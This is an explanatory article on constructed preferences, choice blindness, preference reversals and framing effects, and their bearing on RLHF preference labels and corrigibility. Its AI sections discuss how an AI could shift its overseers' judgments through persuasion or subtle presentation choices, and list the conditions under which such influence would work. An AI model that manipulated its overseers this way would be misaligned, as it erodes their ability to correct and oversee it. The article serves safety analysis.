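# Constructed Preferences and Choice Blindness: How Malleable Is Human Judgment, and What Could an AI Do With It?

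## What does it mean to say that a preference is constructed?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing or answering a question, rather than one they already held and only report. Psychologists have argued since about the 1970s that many preferences are constructed. Some of the most vivid evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people often accept and justify an outcome they did not choose.

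*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment. In one trial, a man looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter used a card trick to hand him the other woman's photograph and asked why he had picked her. He said that she was radiant, that he would sooner have approached her in a bar than the other one, and that he liked earrings. The woman he had really picked wore none, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*.

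The man freely approved of a face he had not chosen moments before, and he gave reasons for his approval. Anyone who relies on human approval, such as a doctor seeking consent or a company training an AI system, therefore has to ask whether it shows what the person wanted all along or was partly produced by the way someone asked.

### Three views of what a preference is

The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 review article *The Construction of Preference* opens with a story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used five years earlier. Three baseball umpires explain how they call pitches. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of what values and preferences are.

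One view is that a preference is like body temperature. A patient has a true temperature, though a thermometer may read a little high or low. On this view, an odd answer is a measurement error, and the remedy is a better instrument or more readings.

One view is that people's preferences exist before anyone asks about them, and that people know them the way they know the multiplication table. If so, asking people is enough to learn what they prefer, and a wrong answer is either a mistake or a lie.

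The umpire who says a pitch is nothing until he calls it represents the constructive view, which holds that preferences commonly come into being during elicitation, the process of getting someone to state a preference. If this view is right, collecting more answers helps much less. A thousand people who answer the same leading question will produce a very steady average, but the question will have helped to create their answers.

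Tversky and Thaler thought the research they had reviewed fitted the constructive view best. Whether preferences are constructed is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from topic to topic. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, where people do not read their answer off a "master list" of preferences. Someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years probably does have a stored preference for tea.

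Suppose a woman has to choose between two flats. She ignores what they have in common, decides that the commute matters most, and plays down the remaining differences until one flat looks plainly better. If the agent had instead asked her for the highest rent she would pay for each, she might have started from a rent she had seen advertised and adjusted it up or down. Slovic lists all of these among the strategies people use to construct preferences. Each is a sensible way to cope with a hard decision, but they may lead her to different flats.

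So a constructed preference isn't necessarily fake or random. The woman has real reasons for her choice and may stand by it for years, but on the constructive view, her answer also depends on cues she picked up while forming it. In *The Construction of Preference*, a collection with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) describe people as using "whatever cues are available", even misleading ones. These cues can come from other people or from machines.

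### Preference, judgment, endorsement and the two invariance principles

A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea above coffee. Economists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa).

A judgment is an assessment of something against a standard, such as "this soup is too salty" or "this bridge will hold." On most accounts, a judgment can be mistaken in a way that a preference, such as a liking for tea, cannot. In practice the two often occur together. A person who marks one written answer as better than another is partly reporting a taste and partly assessing accuracy.

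Endorsement is a person's approval of an option or value on reflection, not just a single response. Someone who scrolls through their phone until two in the morning has repeatedly chosen to continue, but may disapprove of having done so the next day. Researchers who study choice blindness often use the word more loosely. When Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) write in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that participants "endorse the opposite of their chosen alternative", they mean the participants' immediate response. That response doesn't show whether the man with the photograph would have approved of his answer after thinking it over.

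Two principles connect single responses to an underlying preference. One is procedure invariance, which requires that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. A buyer who prefers the red bicycle to the blue one should also be willing to pay more for the red one. More formally, if a person states that option B is worth exactly C in cash, the person should choose B over any sum X smaller than C, and be indifferent between B and X when X equals C. Slovic compares the principle to weighing two objects. The same object should prove heavier whether the two are set against each other on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale.

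Description invariance requires a person to rank options the same way under equivalent descriptions. A shopper who prefers a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" to another yoghurt should still prefer it when the label reads "5% fat". *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) compares this to viewing two neighbouring mountains, where the one that looks taller should still look taller from a different viewpoint.

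Both principles apply only when the two questions or descriptions really are equivalent, and people can dispute whether they are. A failure of invariance can also be interpreted in two ways. If a pan balance and a sliding scale disagree, one of them is faulty, because the objects have weights however they are measured. Someone who thinks preferences also exist before they are measured can reason the same way about two ways of asking, and look for the biased one. On the constructive view, there may be no true preference for either question to measure. Under both interpretations, a failure shows that whoever picks the question has some influence over the answer.

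### How human judgment steers an AI system

Developers of AI systems ask people for preferences on a large scale. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect preference labels by having people read two answers to the same prompt and record which is better, and they use these labels to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how well people are likely to receive it. Some early projects let people say how much better an answer was on an eight-point scale, but reduced the reply to A or B for training. Third, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers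 more likely.

The usual formula for the reward model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the labels people gave.

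Taken literally, the formula puts the body-temperature view into mathematics. Each answer has a hidden quality, and each label is a noisy measurement of it. Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual practice also assumes that it makes no difference who gives the labels or how they are asked, and calls the resulting difficulty the "preference construction problem". A more modest interpretation is that the formula is a way to predict labels, without assuming that answers have hidden qualities. On that interpretation, a high score predicts approval only under conditions like those in which the labellers worked.

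RLHF is now only one part of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert describes it alongside training on example answers and training on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI models also supply some of the feedback that once came only from people, but human judgment still enters at several points. In its July 2026 document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour). The company aims its post-training at the values in a constitution that people wrote and can revise.

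An overseer is a person whose judgments train, evaluate or correct an AI system. Developers would like overseers' endorsement, but a preference label records a single response, made in one sitting, on one screen, under someone's instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether paid labellers follow those instructions or their own values, and whether repeated labelling shifts their preferences.

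### Why a change in the overseer matters

Many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe depend on the AI being corrigible, which means that it accepts correction from the people in charge of it. In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) argues that even a rough approximation of an overseer's preferences would include the preference for a better approximation, so an AI acting on it should help to find and repair its own errors. Developers would then not have to get the system's values exactly right at the start, only close enough to fall within what Christiano calls a broad "basin of attraction", from which correction leads towards acceptable outcomes.

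The argument treats the overseer's preferences as fixed. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), a reply to Christiano, raises the possibility that these preferences are themselves distorted, and lists messages that an AI has optimised for persuasion as one possible source. An AI that faithfully followed its overseer would then follow the distortion too. For the optimistic conclusion to hold, people would also need some tendency to drift back towards their real values, if such values exist.

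Suppose an AI's behaviour occupies a position on a line, and each round of correction closes half the gap between that position and the one its overseer endorses. If the overseer's position stays fixed, a gap of 10 units shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If her position instead moves one unit in the same direction every round, the gap settles at 2 units. Each correction then looks small and routine, but after a hundred rounds the AI's behaviour is nearly a hundred units from what she first endorsed. The figures would be the same whether the overseer was manipulated or had read widely and changed her mind.

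Christiano's partial answer is that an AI considering an action precisely because it is manipulative should have little trouble predicting that the overseer would object. This covers deliberate manipulation reasonably well, but it less clearly covers influence that an overseer would not think to object to, such as the order in which an assistant lists two options. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the concern in its description of corrigibility, which requires an AI to follow a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". If overseers construct some of their preferences while answering, an AI that presents the options to them will have some influence however it behaves, so the requirement depends heavily on which influence counts as inappropriate.

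### What a finding has to show

How serious the worry is depends on how much human judgment changes and in what way. An AI could use a finding in psychology to reshape what its overseers endorse only if the finding shows five things.

1. The response moves. People answer differently from how they would otherwise have answered, which a researcher can learn only by comparing them with a control group or with their own earlier answers.
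2. Someone can choose the direction. A disturbance that scatters answers at random makes overseers less reliable, but it does not let anyone steer them.
3. The movement happens on matters the person cares about. An overseer's opinion of two wallpapers could be very easy to shift without the same being true of her opinion on whether an AI may deceive its users.
4. The change lasts. Endorsement is approval on reflection, so a shift that is gone by the next morning has not altered it. (A preference label is a special case, because it stays in the training data even if the person who gave it thinks better of it an hour later.)
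5. The person does not notice the influence, or notices and does not resist. Overseers who spot it and object can discard the affected answers and change the procedure.

Each kind of evidence, from experiments on wording to studies of persuasion by AI, is best checked against all five. The response of the man with the photograph, for example, moved in a direction the experimenter had picked. But he was judging the looks of two strangers, and the exchange doesn't show what he thought a week later. He didn't mention the swap, and we only infer from this that he didn't notice it.

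Evidence for the five also shouldn't be pieced together from different experiments. If one experiment finds a large shift on a trivial question and another finds a small, lasting shift on a serious one, together they do not show that a large, lasting shift is possible on a serious question.

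## Do people consult a stored ranking when they choose?

If people chose by consulting a ranking they already held, the way they were asked wouldn't change which option ranked higher. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this around 1970 by asking people to choose between gambles and to put a price on each one. Many people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. This is called a preference reversal, in which the option that ranks higher depends on how people are asked. Psychologists and economists have argued about its causes ever since.

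### The bets at the Four Queens

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a game that ran for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players bought 250 chips with their own money and played against a professional dealer, who had a computer and a roulette wheel. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including a sheep rancher, a mathematician and seven local dealers.

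One of the pairs of bets looked like this:

- Safe bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both are worth 9 chips on average:

Safe bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) ≈ 13.2 − 4.2 = 9

In the first half of the game, players chose which bet in each pair to play. In the second half, they saw every bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then spun the wheel to produce a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Players did best by naming their true lowest price, because the stated price determined only whether a sale happened. Asking too much meant missing some good offers, and asking too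 little meant accepting some bad ones.

Slovic reports that players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet then asked a higher price for the long shot. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, this reversal followed 185 of the 229 choices of the safe bet (81%). The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then asking more for the safe bet, happened in only 25 of 255 cases.

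Careless answers would also produce some reversals, but they can't easily explain such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had already worked out what carelessness could do in three experiments with students. Say that a fraction p of answers come from a true preference for the safe bet, and that people misreport their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of answers in which choice and price agree (on the safe bet and on the long shot), b the share in which someone chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. The error rates then cancel out:

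p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side can never exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. The three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no value of p fits. At p = 0.5, the model's closest fit, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but they clearly weren't. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. In one experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings after choosing the safe bet averaged about 3.1 whether or not they went on to reverse.

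Lichtenstein and Slovic had also predicted the direction of the reversals before they ran the experiments. Someone who knows the pattern can therefore determine which of the two bets people rank higher, by asking them either to choose between the bets or to price them.

### How to lose chips without playing

Suppose a player prefers the safe bet but says it is worth 10 chips and the long shot is worth 20. The dealer owns both bets at first.

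1. The dealer sells her the long shot for 20 chips, which is what she said it was worth.
2. The dealer offers to swap it for the safe bet. She agrees, since she prefers the safe bet.
3. The dealer buys the safe bet back for 10 chips, which is what she said that one was worth.

The dealer owns both bets again and the player has 10 fewer chips, though nobody has spun the wheel. They can now repeat the process. Economists call a person in this position a money pump.

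In their third experiment with students, which used real payments, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed their preferences and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only when they heard about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt. One student said that he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, and that he wouldn't change them.

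The money pump's first step is weak because it assumes she would pay as much for a bet as she would sell it for. People usually ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers. Students who named selling prices valued the long shots at $3.56 more than the average winnings, while students who named the most they would pay valued them at 4 cents less. The expected reversals were also less common among the buyers, though 46 of 66 students still made them at a higher rate than the opposite kind. Real players would probably be harder to take money from than the three steps suggest.

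### Grether and Plott try to get rid of it

Economic theory relies on people having consistent rankings, so economists had good reason to hope that the psychologists had made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott said that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

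According to Slovic, the economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws that would make preference reversals irrelevant to economics. One was that people might behave strangely because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions, let people say that they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals remained. Another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of the participants and raised the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less common but still occurred.

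These experiments established that reversals happen but didn't show why. There are two main possibilities. A person's choices might be circular, so that they don't form a ranking. Or the choices might form a consistent ranking that differs from the one implied by the prices, which would be a failure of procedure invariance.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these apart. They added a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices and asked the person to choose between that sum and each bet. For the player who priced the safe bet at 10 chips and the long shot at 20, the sum might be 15. She has already chosen the safe bet over the long shot, so her two further choices give the diagnosis:

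| 15 chips or the long shot? | 15 chips or the safe bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 15 chips | Her choices go in a circle |
| 15 chips | 15 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| 15 chips | Safe bet | She did both |

Between 40% and 50% of responses showed a reversal. Only about 10% of the reversals involved choices that went in a circle. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that people's preferences changed with the method used to elicit them. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

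Slovic warns that "overpricing" means only that a person's price is higher than their choices imply, which doesn't show whether the price or the choices are right. Someone who believes in stored rankings therefore can't conclude from overpricing that pricing is the biased way of asking and that choices should be trusted instead.

The 10% figure may not hold for every kind of decision either. Tversky and colleagues also offered people a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. About three-quarters chose the earlier payment, and about three-quarters put a higher price on the later one. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* reports similar levels of reversal for delayed payments but disagrees about the cause. It found a substantial number of circular choices, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. That would be stronger evidence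 against stored rankings, because it means that even a single way of asking can fail to produce a ranking.

### How people arrive at an answer

The original explanation for the overpriced long shot is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a number already in view and usually don't move far enough from it. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the 79 chips she might win and would have to come down by 70 to reach its average value. For the safe bet, she starts from 12 and has to come down by only 3. If she stops short both times, she will tend to price the long shot higher. Some students in the 1971 experiments multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and left out the possible loss. With the casino bets, that shortcut gives about 13 chips for the long shot and 11 for the safe bet.

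The casino game included a good test of this idea. Lichtenstein and Slovic also offered unfavourable bets, mirror images of the favourable ones, so the long shot carried a small chance of losing 79 chips. A player who starts from the amount she might lose should undervalue that bet when pricing it. When players had chosen such a long shot over its partner, they then gave the partner the better price 76% of the time. Players who simply enjoyed gambling, or who hoped to gain by asking for too much, would have shown the opposite pattern. The evidence is weaker than for the favourable bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, which didn't fit the analysis.

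A related explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people weigh the money on offer more heavily when pricing an option than when choosing between options. If this is right, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Slovic and two colleagues replaced some of the cash with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The remaining 24% must have some other source.

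Part of it may come from the prominence effect, in which the most important feature of the options counts for more when people choose than when they put a number on something. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to compare two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

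"It saves more lives" is a good reason that is easy to think of and defend to others, and it may settle a choice before the person has thought about how much to spend on saving a life. Having to fill in the missing figure makes that question hard to avoid. In another experiment Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but then put a higher money value on the computer. These questions are closer to people's values than the casino gambles were. They also make it hard to maintain that people simply consult their true ranking when they choose, because choosing seems to have a bias of its own.

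According to constraint satisfaction theory, the features of the options influence a person's emerging choice, which also changes how the person sees those features. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested this with imaginary job offers. One job had better pay and holidays but a 35-minute commute and a cubicle, while the other had an 18-minute commute and a private office. Students rated these features before they saw the offers, just after choosing, and again later.

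By the time participants chose a job, they liked its good features more and minded its drawbacks less. Earlier experiments had shown that most of this shift comes before the decision, so people aren't only justifying a choice they have already made. But the shift strengthened people's existing leanings and did not reverse them. It also faded. In an experiment with 28 students, ratings of the features' desirability were back to about their original level a week later. In another, with 82 students, ratings in three of the four groups returned to about their original level within about 15 minutes.

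Simon and colleagues conclude that such changes don't last, but the ratings of how important each feature was had not fully returned to their starting values after a week. Before the offers appeared, students gave the same average importance, 5.7 out of 8, to the features that would later favour their choice and to those that would count against it. Straight after the choice the averages were 5.9 and 4.6, and a week later they were 5.2 and 4.7. The gap had shrunk from 1.3 points to 0.5, and with only 28 students it is hard to know whether the remaining gap was more than chance. The jobs were also imaginary, and someone who works in a real one every day has more reason to keep thinking about the decision.

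Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and other psychologists developed in the 2000s, puts more emphasis on memory. Someone thinking of selling a mug asks herself a series of questions, such as what is good about keeping it and what she could do with the money. The reasons that come to mind first make later ones harder to recall, so the question she starts with has more influence on her decision. Sellers tend to start with reasons to keep the mug and buyers with reasons to keep their money, which would help explain why sellers ask for more than buyers offer.

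### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

All of these accounts leave open how much of a person's valuation existed before the question was asked. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in their 2003 article *Coherent Arbitrariness* that the amount can be small even when the person's prices look sensible. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay. They knew that a random draw might hold them to either answer.

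Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The article's title refers to this pattern, in which the level of the prices depended on an irrelevant number but their order made sense.

To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know what keyboards cost, Ariely and colleagues tested something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. After people heard it for 30 seconds, the researchers asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Both groups then named the payment they would need for sounds of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent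 group for 60. Both groups wanted steadily more for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

In a further experiment with longer noises and higher payments, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and people with low numbers asked for $3.55. But when everyone ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their social security numbers made no detectable difference to the rankings. The anchor had changed how much money people wanted, but apparently not how much they disliked the noise compared with other things.

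Economists who ran similar experiments over the next decade or so often found much weaker anchoring, so the more than threefold difference for the keyboard, which came from one class of 55 students, is probably larger than usual.

People may have something like a stored ranking for some comparisons, such as a good wine over an ordinary one, while having only a vague idea of what either wine is worth to them in dollars. Comparing two things helps because each gives a standard for judging the other. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment about two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When people saw only one of the candidates, those who saw the first gave a more favourable judgment than those who saw the second, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who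 saw both preferred the second.

People sometimes lack even a rough ranking. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Do people discover their preferences or make them?

The best evidence on the other side comes from markets. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared decisions inside and outside markets and varied the incentives, feedback and amount of repetition. Slovic says this research and earlier experiments by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu finally eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether made reversals less frequent. Trading alone doesn't seem to be enough to eliminate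 them, since reversals also occurred in an earlier experiment where people could trade the bets.

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He thinks people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them in an unfamiliar situation. On this view, a first answer at a casino game is a beginner's attempt, and the reversals reflect inexperience more than the lack of a ranking.

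If people are discovering a value they already held, groups that start with different bids should end up with similar ones. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having groups of six to eight students bid against one another for payment to hear the noise. Some groups had first considered an anchor of 10 cents and others an anchor of a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed far apart. For a 60-second noise, the average bid was 67 cents after the low anchor and $2.11 after the high one.

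Bidders in these groups may have been learning from one another what a normal price was, rather than what the noise was worth to them. Something similar could explain part of the improvement in other markets, since Cox and Grether found that people adjusted their bids towards the market price. Plott could fairly reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes is very little practice. The experiment also had no penalty for inconsistency, which may be the condition that matters most. But people rarely lose money for contradicting themselves in everyday life, so even if Plott is right, many of their judgments will still be those of beginners.

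Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who has published many demonstrations of constructed preferences, thinks researchers have overstated how much preferences are constructed. He argues that people also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things they may not have encountered yet. Someone can be disposed to love a food before anyone has cooked it, so the wording on a menu can't have created that disposition. The disposition shows when she eats the food, but experiments on constructed preferences mostly ask people to choose between descriptions. His argument seems right for tastes that depend on the senses. It's less clear what experience would reveal an inherent preference about how much to spend on saving a life.

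Part of the disagreement is about the word "constructed". Warren and colleagues point out in *Values and preferences* (2011) that it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person works it out at the time of choosing. A preference can be worked out each time and still hardly ever change, as when a traveller compares prices and times afresh before every trip but always ends up on the cheapest train. Warren and colleagues think that context affects nearly all preferences to some extent, and that it is more useful to ask how much calculation goes into them, which depends on goals, mental limits and experience. For anyone hoping to influence an answer, though, the effect of context is what matters, and the casino experiments are direct evidence of it, since the same players gave different rankings in different tasks.

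Experience seems to make preferences steadier. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 84 students make 45 choices between annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and payment, and then rate all the noises. In a group that had listened to some noises beforehand, 35% of the first nine choices conflicted with the final ratings, compared with 21% of the last nine. Some of this drop may be due to timing, because the last choices came just before the ratings.

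People who felt surer of their preferences were not more consistent in their choices. Before the 45 choices, one group practised on easy decisions, in which one option was plainly worse, and another group practised on hard trade-offs. The easy group later expressed stronger preferences, but its choices agreed with its ratings no better than the hard group's did. Hoeffler and Ariely interpreted the agreement as somewhat worse, although the overall difference was not statistically significant.

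People can have a steady preference that they didn't start with, because they remember their earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. In their fifth experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three different noises in turn, each with its own anchor. The anchors rose from 10 cents to 50 and then 90 for some students, and fell from 90 to 10 for others. The students' final answers followed the first anchor rather than the latest one. Those who had started at 90 cents and just considered 10 asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had just considered 90.

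## How far do wording and defaults move choices?

Choosing between two bets and pricing them are different tasks, so someone who believes in stored rankings can attribute preference reversals to the change of task. That explanation is harder to apply to framing and default effects, because the task stays the same. In framing experiments, researchers describe the same outcomes in different words. In default experiments, they keep the options the same but change which one people get if they do nothing.

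### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. Each student read one version of a choice between two programmes:

| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
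|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will: 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means 400 die, so both versions describe the same two programmes. The risky programme also saves 200 people on average. Yet support for the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

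Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect. In 1999, psychologists pooled more than 40 experiments of this type and found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss. The Many Labs Replication Project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples. It found a Cohen's d of about 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. For a choice between two options, a d of 0.6 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people picking one of them.

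The effect also doesn't depend much on the details of the story. In 2022, a team led by the psychologist Michael DeKay replaced the human lives with money, animals or crops, used larger and smaller numbers, and tried 13 probabilities. The average effect was about 26 percentage points.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the scenario in the disease problem was no longer far-fetched. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries who took an online survey between March and May 2020. The framing effect was larger than in Many Labs, and larger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. It also varied substantially between countries.

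*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 Americans imagined being in charge of relaxing their state's restrictions in the autumn of 2020. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. But among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, 66% chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 46% in the deaths version, a gap of 20 points. That subgroup is too small to settle anything, though its result points away from the idea that people resist framing when they take a decision seriously. Gaines also compared the overall result with 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, and none was as large as the original one.

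So the effect on the disease problem is real, and about 20 to 30 points is a reasonable guess at its usual size. The problem is about life and death, but it is imaginary, and hardly anyone has an existing opinion about it.

### Gains, losses and hints

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than that between winning $110 and $120. In the lives-saved version, people compare the outcomes with everyone dying, so 200 survivors are a gain. In the deaths version, they compare them with nobody dying, so 400 deaths are a loss.

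In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money that a typical person values a gain of x at about x^0.88, and a loss of x at about −2.25 × x^0.88. Applied to lives, with the probabilities taken at face value, these formulas give:

Lives saved, sure programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

Lives saved, risky programme: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

Deaths, sure programme: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439

Deaths, risky programme: 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418

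The sure programme comes out ahead in the first version and the risky one in the second. The reversal comes from the exponent, which makes three times as many deaths feel less than three times as bad, so a gamble that risks 600 deaths looks better than it would to someone who just counted them. The figure of 2.25 makes losses count for more than gains of the same size, but it plays no part in the reversal because it multiplies both options in the deaths version. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which would make the sure gain more attractive and the sure loss more unpleasant.

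The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have a different explanation. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), they point out that logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because the listener can draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of words. People tend to describe things in terms of whatever has increased. For example, they are more likely to call a glass half full if it was empty before than if it was full. A patient who hears that 85% of people survive a treatment can therefore guess that 85% is better than usual, while "15% die" suggests that the death rate is higher than usual. If so, it makes sense for the patient to think better of the treatment after hearing the first description.

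McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add a second argument, which doesn't depend on hints. Violating description invariance implies a mistake only if one option is really better for the person choosing, and often neither is. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without an exact figure in mind. If she buys it for $15 under one description but not under another, neither choice goes against anything she values. People can also hold two values without having decided which comes first. The article's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt a duty to leave France to fight the Nazis and a duty to stay with his mother. A description that brings one of these duties to mind may tip the decision without making it irrational.

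The second argument is close to the constructive view of preferences. According to this argument, the wording did determine the choice, but this was not a failure of reasoning.

### Testing the two explanations

One test is to add the information that the disease problem leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the risky programme gives both possible outcomes. Prospect theory predicts the same choices whether or not the description mentions the 400, as long as people keep the same reference point. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 pairs of descriptions on two samples, one of 906 people and one of 521. Choices depended heavily on whether a description mentioned the good outcomes, the bad ones or both, which prospect theory does not predict.

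Some earlier experiments had suggested that the framing effect disappears when the descriptions are complete. DeKay and Dou still found an effect, but only 97 people had chosen between complete descriptions. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions, and found the effect again. Missing information therefore explains only part of the original result. The rest could come from reference points, as in prospect theory, or from hints in the wording, since a speaker who mentions every outcome still has to choose whether to talk about saving or dying.

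Experiments on animals provide some evidence for reference points, since wording can't influence the animals. Researchers trained some starlings to expect one pellet of food and others to expect seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. The starlings that expected seven, for which four was a disappointment, were more willing to gamble, like the people who read about deaths. This shows that reference points can affect choices without language. It doesn't show that they explain the disease problem, because the birds had been through different experiences, whereas the students had only read different sentences.

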